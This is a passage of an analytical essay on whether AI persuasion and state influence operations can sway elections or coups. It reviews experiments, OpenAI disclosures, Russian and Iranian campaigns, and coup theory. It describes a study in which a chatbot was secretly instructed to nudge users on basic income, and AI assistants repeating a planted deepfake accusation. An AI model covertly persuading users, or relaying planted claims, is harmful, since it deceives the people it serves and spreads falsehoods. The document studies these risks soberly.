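A voter also has to act, and a conversation that changes their mind may not get them to do so. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing required entering a name and email address on another website. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

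Across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost entirely unrelated to the effect on signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies). The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who did not.

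This suggests that swaying an election involves two separate tasks, winning over opponents and getting supporters to vote. The second may be easier for a chatbot, but it adds few votes. Suppose half of a country's voters favour one side, and an operation talks to a fifth of that side's supporters and makes each 2.4 percentage points more likely to vote, about the increase American supporters reported after hearing their own side's case. That side's vote share would rise by roughly a tenth of a point.

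Evidence is mixed on whether AI can persuade people to give money. In their experiment comparing AI with human canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, with a new bonus, neither effect was detectable. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but gave the same amount to charity whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. People's reports of how convincing they found a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to what they do next. The two studies' results may differ because the model in the canvassing experiment was instructed to raise money by a method that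 researchers had already tested.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these experiments start by having a person talk to a persuasive chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade.

They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, similar to the commercial ones, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. Their trust in it rose over that time. On 4 August 2026 the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

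- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

In the hidden instruction, the researchers told the model to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, then mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. The model could do this at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into everyday questions about work and money. They paid participants in every group to hold at least ten conversations a week.

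Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, which barely passed the usual test for statistical significance. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden campaign raised the share of people who would have voted for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point (with a range from −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation raised it by 21 points.

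Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and a list of suggested topics to everyone's home page, which nearly doubled that share, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention. The assistant raised the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations. A more divisive subject would have given the assistant fewer chances, since abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent.

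The hidden messages also had little effect on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimate that receiving at least one shifted views by 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings got more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their views moved no further. A typical hidden message contained 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open chat. This fits the finding that persuasion depends on how much information a chatbot can deliver, since a passing remark can't include much.

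Even so, the treated group was slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. An AI company that pushed harder would influence voters more but also lose more customers.

Regular survey-takers may be easier for AI to persuade than other voters, so the usual survey results may overstate its effect. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried the same two models on paid survey-takers from Prolific, the recruitment company that supplied participants for most of the British experiments. A single conversation about basic income moved them by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other, compared with 0.36 among the voters in the main experiment. The comparison is loose because the two samples did not use the models in the same way.

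### What the field experiment does not test

Velez and colleagues modelled a company that quietly changes the instructions of its own popular chatbot. Few foreign states could do that, because few have influence over a chatbot that the target country's voters use every day. A foreign operator would more often have to approach voters through false accounts, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

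Unlike the assistant, a false acquaintance can begin the conversation, steer it to politics and return to the subject next week. It has no product to protect, so if a voter becomes suspicious, it loses only one account. It would be open about its opinion and hide only who it was, which makes the exchange more like the open conversation, which had a 21-point effect, than the passing remarks. But the people in the open conversation were finishing a survey that paid $10. A stranger who starts arguing about pensions has nothing to hold people's attention, and most will stop replying.

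The effect of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, is harder to estimate. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with them, and it would be difficult to do ethically. People may confide in one companion for months, whereas participants used a general assistant for only four weeks. Participants who trusted the assistant before the hidden campaign moved more than those who did not (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance.

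The design may also understate how much a determined operator could shift voters. The researchers changed only the model's instructions, without training it to persuade, and asked it to be restrained. They tested one issue, and participants had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive material. But the design may overstate the effect in other ways, because basic income is easier to argue about than a presidential candidate and participants were paid to talk to the model.

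Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in real life as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is a fair objection to claims of very large effects, but a weaker one to claims of small effects, because a one-point shift in an election is almost impossible to see from outside, and some states that use AI for propaganda have hardly tried long conversations.

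Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most experiments measure something close to persuasion. A foreign intelligence service posing as a voter's friend would be manipulating them, even if every fact it offered were true. There is much less evidence on political manipulation, so the experimental figures are a rough guide to how far such an operation could shift voters, and may be too high or too low.

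### How many people an operation would have to reach

A simple calculation connects the experiments to election results. The gain in a party's share of the vote is

people reached (as a share of votes cast) × shift per person × share of the shift that lasts × share of those people who vote.

In a country where 10 million people vote, an operation would need about 1.4 million conversations to change 300,000 votes. This assumes that one conversation moves 21 percent of people to the other side, as the open conversation about basic income did, that the shift lasts, and that everyone reached votes. The operation would reach 14 percent of voters and gain 3 percentage points, roughly the average that Levin found for foreign help of every kind.

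Every assumption in that example is generous. If only a third of the shift lasts until election day and only 70 percent of the people reached vote, the operation needs 6.1 million conversations. Conversations in the last week would lose less of their effect, but the operator would have to hold all of them in that week.

The shift per person is the most generous assumption, because it was measured on a policy that few people had strong views about. The next table uses the before-and-after effects on candidate choice that Lin and colleagues measured, and assumes that everyone who is reached votes. Figures above 100 percent mean that talking to every voter once would not be enough.

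| Shift per conversation | Voters to reach for a 3-point gain if the whole shift lasts | If a third of it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 points (basic income) | 14% | 43% |
| 7.2 points (Poilievre, Canada) | 42% | 125% |
| 5.0 points (Carney, Canada) | 60% | 180% |
| 2.1 points (Harris, United States) | 143% | 429% |

The effects of several conversations with the same person might add up, which would lower these figures. Nobody has tested this for candidates, and there was no sign of it in the hidden campaign on basic income. The table also assumes that ordinary voters move as much as survey-takers do, although the field experiment suggests they move less.

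Reaching people is the larger difficulty. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit for their experiment, offered them money, and enrolled 4,423, or about one in 1,100. At that rate, an operator who wrote to all 10 million voters would start about 9,000 conversations. Even if those conversations shifted voters by 21 points, they would change fewer than 2,000 votes, or 0.02 percent of the total. The comparison is unfavorable to the operator, because the researchers asked for months of participation and replying to a casual message takes much less effort. But a casual message would need a response rate more than a hundred times higher to reach 14 percent of voters, and the operator would then have to keep each of them talking for several minutes.

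An operator could also reach voters through a chatbot they already used, if it controlled that chatbot. If a quarter of the electorate used it and the hidden campaign had the effect that Velez and colleagues measured, the gain would be about a quarter of a point. At the top of their range, the gain would be 0.9 points. A more direct approach is limited because people rarely bring up elections with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, weeks before the American midterm elections, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

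The calculation so far leaves out the opponent's response. Suppose conversations move 5 points from one candidate to the other among the voters they reach. An operator who reaches 30 percent of voters gains 1.5 points. If the rival party uses the same tools and reaches 20 percent, the net gain falls to half a point, and if it also reaches 30 percent, the gain is zero. The rival can also rebut the operator's claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase.

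A domestic party is usually better placed than a foreign service to hold these conversations with voters. It can say who it is, write to its own members and send a volunteer to the door. The foreign service gains most where the party it opposes cannot reply, for example because that party learns of the operation too late or the government the service is helping controls the platforms.

An operation can still decide a very close vote by shifting far less than 3 points. In Moldova's referendum on the European Union, moving 5,500 people, half the margin, from Yes to No would have reversed the result. If conversations shifted support by an average of 5 points and the effect did not fade, that would have taken 110,000 conversations, fewer than the number of people whom police say Ilan Shor's network paid. But most Moldovans already had a view on Europe, so the effect might have been closer to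 the 2 points measured for Harris. It would then have taken conversations with about 260,000 people, or one voter in six, and the pro-European side could have held conversations too.

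## State influence operations that already use AI

Hanhijärvi (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* that influence networks linked to Russia and China have used AI tools since at least 2022. These networks run influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to shift opinion while concealing who is behind them. Their audiences, unlike participants in the persuasion experiments, are not paid to listen. The operations are also harder to measure. A campaign can publish thousands of articles that few people read, and a video can reach a million people without changing a vote, so output, audience and changes in opinion each need separate evidence. There is plenty of evidence about output, some about audiences and almost none about changes in opinion.

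### What a campaign needs

OpenAI and a group of disinformation researchers set out four conditions for an influence operation that uses a language model. A suitable model has to exist, the operators need reliable access to it, they have to get its output to people, and the output has to change what those people think.

Operators can now find a model easily, and losing access to one is a minor inconvenience at most. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so Russian operators disguise their location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a campaign that Anthropic exposed that year to an operator whose work OpenAI had disrupted the year before. An operator blocked by every company can still download a model that no company controls.

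AI reduces the work of writing more than any other part of an influence operation. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran false American accounts, had a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. A language model can write that much in fluent English in minutes. But the team published only two or three items per person each week, so if the count is complete, most of the agency's labour went into other work, such as looking after 470 pages, accounts and groups.

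Distribution is harder to automate. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave operators more volume and better translations but did not solve their main problem of getting material in front of people in a believable way. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) likewise found that the campaigns the company had stopped gained no significant audience by using its services.

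### Russian trolls in 2016

The best measurement of a state campaign's effect on voters predates generative AI. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names with a polling firm. The firm surveyed them between April and late October 2016 and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and identified the Russian ones using Twitter's list of state-sponsored accounts. They could then check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more.

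The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds, but 1 percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

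Eady and colleagues found no sign that the Russian posts helped Trump. They estimated the effect on his vote at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent range from −1.15 to 0.78. They also found no meaningful link between the posts and either people's positions on eight campaign issues or how far apart people thought the candidates were.

That range allows for a larger effect than headlines about the study suggested. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the states that decided the election, by less than 0.8 points each, and a shift at the top of the range could have mattered there. A shift that large would have required Russian posts to move about 12 of the 1,496 respondents to Trump. This is unlikely because the posts went mainly to Trump's supporters, but the sample is too small to exclude it. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations on 17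 of their 18 measures of issue positions and polarisation. That excludes an effect as large as the one Velez and colleagues measured for a single open conversation with a chatbot, but not one as small as the effect of their hidden campaign.

The study also has limits that more respondents would not fix. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person read. They did not randomly assign who saw the posts, and they left out images, videos and every other platform, including Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian material there.

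The largest omission is the theft and release of Democratic emails, which required hackers and material worth stealing. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that the leaks may have changed news coverage in the last weeks of the campaign and softened the damage from the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording of Trump's lewd remarks about women. Eady and colleagues found no effect from mass posting, the part of the 2016 operation that AI has since made cheapest.

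Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have done most of its damage by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about Trump's legitimacy may have made people more willing to believe later claims of fraud. A state trying to weaken a rival might count that as a success, but one trying to put a particular candidate in office gains little from it and may leave its candidate looking like a foreign puppet.

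### A Russian-linked news site

DCWeekly.org, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional design. Its operators started using AI partway through the operation, which gave researchers a rare before-and-after comparison. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023.

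Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the source's name with their own. After that date they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the articles, so the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, one of which described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump and casting Democrats in a negative light.

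The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues measured this against the site's busier months, excluding a slow period just before the change that would have exaggerated the increase. The range of subjects also widened by about half on their measure. Before September 2023, the operators could use only sources that already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could take a Fox News report or a Russian-language article and add the slant themselves.

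The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site began using GPT-3 and ten from after. Both sets moved readers towards the article's main claim by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. GPT-3 was weak by present standards, so a newer model might be more persuasive than the copied articles.

The site more than doubled its output, but this may not have doubled its influence. Wack and colleagues had no readership figures, and the people in their survey had agreed to read whatever they were given. They think the routine articles mostly served to make the site look genuine enough to launch invented stories. One of these claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. AI made the routine articles easier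 to produce, but the site's influence depended on about a dozen carefully made stories and on the Americans who chose to share them.

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found a similar pattern in other campaigns. AI mainly made production faster and larger in scale, although researchers had expected it to make influence operations more sophisticated.

### Russian and Chinese tools

Hanhijärvi's comparison of Russia and China draws on published sources and an expert workshop, with evidence up to September 2025. Russian-linked operators mostly use AI tools anyone can buy, because Russia cannot invest enough to build its own. Chinese-linked operators can use strong domestic models to support operations, gather data and tailor messages to individual users. Hanhijärvi expects this gap to persist, but it may matter less than it seems, since tailoring added very little in the British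 persuasion experiments.

The clearest view of what a Chinese operator would like to do comes from internal documents of the technology company GoLaxy, which were leaked to researchers. According to Lawfare's notes on *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with Vanderbilt University researchers, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, false identities that behave like real people online. The company's public platform works with the supercomputer maker Sugon and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

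The targets included the Hong Kong protests of 2020 and Taiwan's 2024 election. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported only that the company "seems to be" using generative AI to build operations in both places. The same article quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that operators could now develop and deliver material at a speed and scale never seen before.

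None of this shows that the system changed anyone's mind, and a company selling propaganda tools has good reason to make them sound powerful. Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te, the presidential candidate Beijing most opposed, although his party lost its majority in the legislature. In Hong Kong, Beijing had powers that a foreign intervener would lack. It imposed a national security law and the police arrested activists, so any effect of propaganda can't be separated from the fear of prison.

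### What OpenAI found in 2026

OpenAI can see unusually well how campaigns work because it can read what operators type. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that Russian operators promoted. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October, covers one Russian campaign in Latin America and one Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes both campaigns in detail. The table separates the work that ChatGPT did from the rest.

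| Campaign | Work done with ChatGPT | Other work | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (Russian) | Social media posts and replies, logos | A website of mostly copied research, and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia | Few views for a typical post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel |
| Social Research Center (Russian, in Latin America) | Reports to superiors, fake leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings | A front organisation with local researchers | Some false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials |
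| Seven false journalists (Iranian) | Editing articles, pitches to editors, batches of comments, internal reports | Getting publications to accept the articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers; little response to the comments |

OpenAI published no evidence that any of the three campaigns changed public opinion. It rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the operators' own accounts. It placed the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Latin American campaign in Category Five, the first campaign it had disrupted at that level. A high rating means that a claim spread widely, but people may have heard it without believing it.

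The campaign with the widest reach used AI least for its public material. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators in Latin America mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign content. The center employed people in Latin America who seem to have thought they were doing honest research. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes operatives impersonating officials, planting stories in genuine news outlets and tricking schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. These tactics resemble Soviet ones from the 1970s. OpenAI said that both October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

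The internal reports are a poor source for judging success. The operatives told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had reason to present failures as successes, and a chatbot makes such reports easier to write and more impressive. Fact-checks and denials do confirm that some of the stories circulated. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that nobody had previously traced these campaigns to Russia, so that link stayed hidden until OpenAI looked at the operators' accounts.

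The Iranian campaign comes closest to a fair comparison of methods, because the same operators used AI for two kinds of material at once. They used it to write comments in bulk for social media, where researchers found few likes, views or replies. They also used it to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Real editors published these articles, which gave them each publication's existing audience. The operators placed only about seven articles a month between July 2025 and October 2026, or one for each fake journalist.

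Propagandists also use AI for office work that the public never sees. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, using it to produce articles. DiResta judges that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion is still an open question.

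### The fake video of James Talarico

Russian operators also used AI video in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, accused Russia of a campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes the campaign's fake celebrities urging people not to support Democrats.

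The most widely seen case was a video, probably made with AI, that appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. A week later copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

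Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who also worked on the DCWeekly study, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network that made false accusations against Kamala Harris and Tim Walz in 2024. The accounts that shared the new material had also shared the network's earlier work. A second video targeted the Ohio candidate Sherrod Brown and attributed invented claims to a real former intern. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

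Nobody has published an estimate of how many Texans the Talarico video influenced. If a quarter of its first-day viewers were Texan voters, which is probably generous, and it turned one in twenty of them against Talarico, the video would have changed about 10,600 votes, or 0.13 percent of the roughly 8 million cast in a Texas midterm election. That would decide only an extremely close race. A shocking accusation might do more damage per viewer than an advertisement, but many viewers probably already disliked Talarico, as strong Republicans disliked Hillary Clinton in 2016.

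AI assistants then repeated the false claim, which was a newer development. Almost a day after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several of them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, the AI summary above Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claim. Google's summary cited pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who formerly ran the US government's centre on foreign influence, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

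Brandt argues that the claim filled a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. Journalists have not had time to check a story that is hours old, so an assistant searching for material finds only the accusation. Search engines have had the same weakness for years, and in the 2010s they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects that few reliable sources covered. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to plant material for chatbots or just benefited when they picked it up.

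Brandt sees chatbots as a new distribution channel that gives a planted claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". That authority may matter more than the number of people reached. Someone who asks an assistant about an accusation has usually heard it already and may be trying to check it, so a wrong answer removes a chance to correct the lie. NewsGuard's test shows that the assistants could make this mistake. How many voters asked, and what they then believed, is unknown. The effect should shrink quickly as reporters publish rebuttals, so an operator would have to time the lie for the last day or two before the vote.

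### Personas instead of posts

Most of the AI content in these campaigns was the equivalent of a cheap leaflet. Many researchers worry more about software that could run thousands of coordinated fake personas, which would remember earlier conversations, adjust to what works and support one another in public. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, calls such networks swarms and treats them as a plausible next step.

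It is reasonable to expect more from personas. Voters scroll past a post, but a persona can reply to them, and in the British experiments conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. A group of personas could also make a rare opinion look common. Because each persona writes fresh text, investigators would lose the repeated phrases that often expose false accounts, as OpenAI and its co-authors noted in their early work on language models.

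Present models are good enough to run such personas, but the difficulty is still getting real people to pay attention to them. In the earlier example of a country with 10 million voters, suppose each persona holds the attention of 200 voters whom no other persona reaches. If conversations shift those voters by 5 points, as they did for Mark Carney in Canada, and the whole shift lasts, a 3-point gain would take 30,000 successful personas. A state could easily pay to run that many, but the Iranian operators, who used AI to write their comments, got almost no replies.

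Building an audience is possible. The Burke Institute's operators generated logos for about a dozen Telegram channels, and if each had 15,000 followers, the total would be about 180,000 across several countries, including the United States, Germany, France, Poland and Turkey. Some followers may have been fake accounts or people who followed several channels. But people read these channels, which is closer to the 2016 experience on Twitter than to a conversation.

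The most successful personas in 2026 each dealt with a few people in useful positions. Seven false journalists won over editors, and one invented director ran an organisation of real researchers. A foreign service may therefore gain more from a few convincing identities aimed at editors, officials or party workers than from thousands that talk to voters. But winning over an editor does not by itself change readers' minds.

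If Kuran's thresholds describe how revolts spread, a false crowd might also matter more in an uprising than in an election. The PRISONBREAK network relied on this idea when it urged Iranians to revolt. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* argues that uneven training data may limit fully automated campaigns elsewhere, which is most likely in languages with little text online. It also finds that strong states are not immune, because political actors who can organise online influence may use the same tools at home.

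No published case documents an AI swarm changing an election, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the known campaigns are only those that someone detected. OpenAI can describe operators who typed their plans into ChatGPT, but an intelligence service that runs its own model leaves no such record with an American company. Chinese operators are the most likely to work this way, and outsiders know the least about their results.

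## Coups and the loyalty of officers

Nine of the thirteen coup attempts that the United States backed during the Cold War succeeded. A coup targets a few people in useful positions, as the most effective false identities of 2026 did. Its success depends more on officers who command troops near the palace than on voters. AI that could change officers' beliefs might therefore affect a coup more than an election, but only if soldiers' beliefs determine whether they join.

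### Why officers join

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled data on every known coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had lived through several. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political views had little to do with the side they took. They felt responsible for their soldiers and did not want to lose them in a fight against the winners. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election, in which officers back the cause they prefer.

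Singh calls a coup a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes the definition: "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Every officer is trying to guess what the others will do, so plotters succeed by convincing the army that they have already won. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that this explains why coups seldom cause many deaths and why plotters rush to capture the radio station.

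Singh's model is a standard game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose Colonel Vega and Colonel Ruiz each command half the troops in a capital. Vega wants the president gone and Ruiz does not. In the table, Vega's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

| | Ruiz joins the coup | Ruiz stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **Vega joins the coup** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
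| **Vega stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If both colonels join the coup, neither gains by switching sides alone, and the same is true if both stay loyal. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability Ruiz gives to Vega joining. Joining is worth *p* to Ruiz and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − *p*), so Ruiz joins once *p* passes 75 percent, even though he would rather keep the president. Vega needs to be only 25 percent sure that Ruiz will join. An announcement that the whole army has joined can raise both estimates at once, and if both colonels believe it, both will join.

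In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, describes how plotters who hold only a tenth of the army can win. The rest may all prefer the old leader, but asking each other about it is dangerous, so each of them sees a silent majority that seems to accept the new one.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though its leaders had the support of the top commanders and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side kept spreading misinformation that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

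The beliefs that plotters try to spread also have to be credible. Orbach, a historian who has written on the plots against Hitler, objects that Singh underrates ideology. In July 1944 the German conspirators kept assuring other officers that the whole army was with them. But everyone involved assumed that soldiers would not turn on Hitler while he lived, so the assurances stopped working once it was clear that he had survived the bomb. When young Japanese officers seized central Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided commanders considered joining them until the emperor, whom the rebels themselves regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress the revolt.

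### The rank of the plotters

Singh sorts coups by whether they were led by generals, by the majors and colonels who command fighting units, or by captains and lower ranks, and finds that coups led by higher ranks succeeded more often. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, used a newer dataset of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. They divided plotters by political position rather than rank, because some armies have dozens of generals with no influence. Insiders such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas succeeded in 76.4 percent of attempts (about 146 of 191), and all other officers in 29 percent (about 83 of 286).

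Singh argues that coups led by senior commanders succeed more often because these officers can call a meeting, telephone the garrisons and control what the rest of the army hears. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, replies that the reason may be that higher-ranking officers have more troops and weapons. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that coups are not a random sample, because plotters choose when to act. They move when their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept. That would explain why the rate has stayed near one half even as attempts have become rarer. If Capozza is right, better information or a better broadcast would lead to more coups, because plotters would reach the odds they require sooner, but it would not make each coup much more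 likely to succeed.

### Guatemala, 1954

From 1 May 1954, a radio station calling itself the Voice of Liberation told Guatemalans it was broadcasting from a rebel camp in the jungle. A CIA team and a few Guatemalan exiles recorded most of the programmes in Florida and transmitted them from neighbouring countries. When Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel, crossed the border on 18 June with fewer than 500 men, the station reported large rebel columns advancing on the capital.

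One of the station's tricks worked much like a deepfake. An air force officer who had defected refused to record an appeal to other pilots. David Atlee Phillips, the CIA officer who ran the station, later wrote that his announcers got the man drunk, secretly taped him saying what he would tell the pilots, and broadcast an edited version. President Jacobo Árbenz, afraid that more pilots would defect, grounded the air force.

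The rebels did badly. About thirty soldiers at Gualán beat a force of more than a hundred, and police and dockworkers drove off the attack on Puerto Barrios. But the army's main force, at Zacapa, would not fight, and its officers let Árbenz know that he should resign. He tried to arm civilians, but the army command refused, and he resigned on 27 June.

Singh's theory fits the outcome, since officers abandoned a president they expected to lose. But commanders at Zacapa were close enough to see how weak Castillo Armas was. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed Guatemalans from both sides for *Shattered Hope* (1991), concluded that the officers feared the United States might send troops if they crushed the rebels. Washington had flown arms to Honduras and Nicaragua in May, and its navy was stopping ships bound for Guatemala.

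That fear changes the colonels' payoffs. Suppose that if both stay loyal, an invasion might follow and put Ruiz in prison, changing his payoff from 3 to −3. If the chance of invasion is one in four, his expected payoff when both stay loyal falls to 1.5, and he joins the coup once he is 60 percent sure that Vega will join, rather than 75 percent. If the chance is above one half, he joins whatever Vega does.

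The Guatemalan officers' fear of an American invasion was partly mistaken, because American policymakers thought the stakes too low to send troops. In that sense the CIA did win by persuasion. But the bluff depended on a fleet offshore and on decades of American marines occupying neighbouring countries. AI could have given the CIA's radio station, the Voice of Liberation, better scripts and a fake recording of a defecting pilot, but the same broadcasts would have achieved much less for a state that nobody expected to invade.

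### The Congo, 1960

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960, and its army mutinied within days. On 5 September President Joseph Kasavubu went on the radio to dismiss the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, whom Washington regarded as a Soviet client. Lumumba responded on the radio by dismissing Kasavubu. United Nations officials then closed the station and the airports. The closures hurt Lumumba more, because Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river, and Lumumba could not fly in loyal troops.

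On 14 September the army's chief of staff, Colonel Joseph Mobutu, announced on the radio that he was "neutralising" both men until the end of the year. Larry Devlin, the CIA's station chief, wrote in his memoirs that he had promised American recognition, and $5,000 for the plotters' families if the coup failed.

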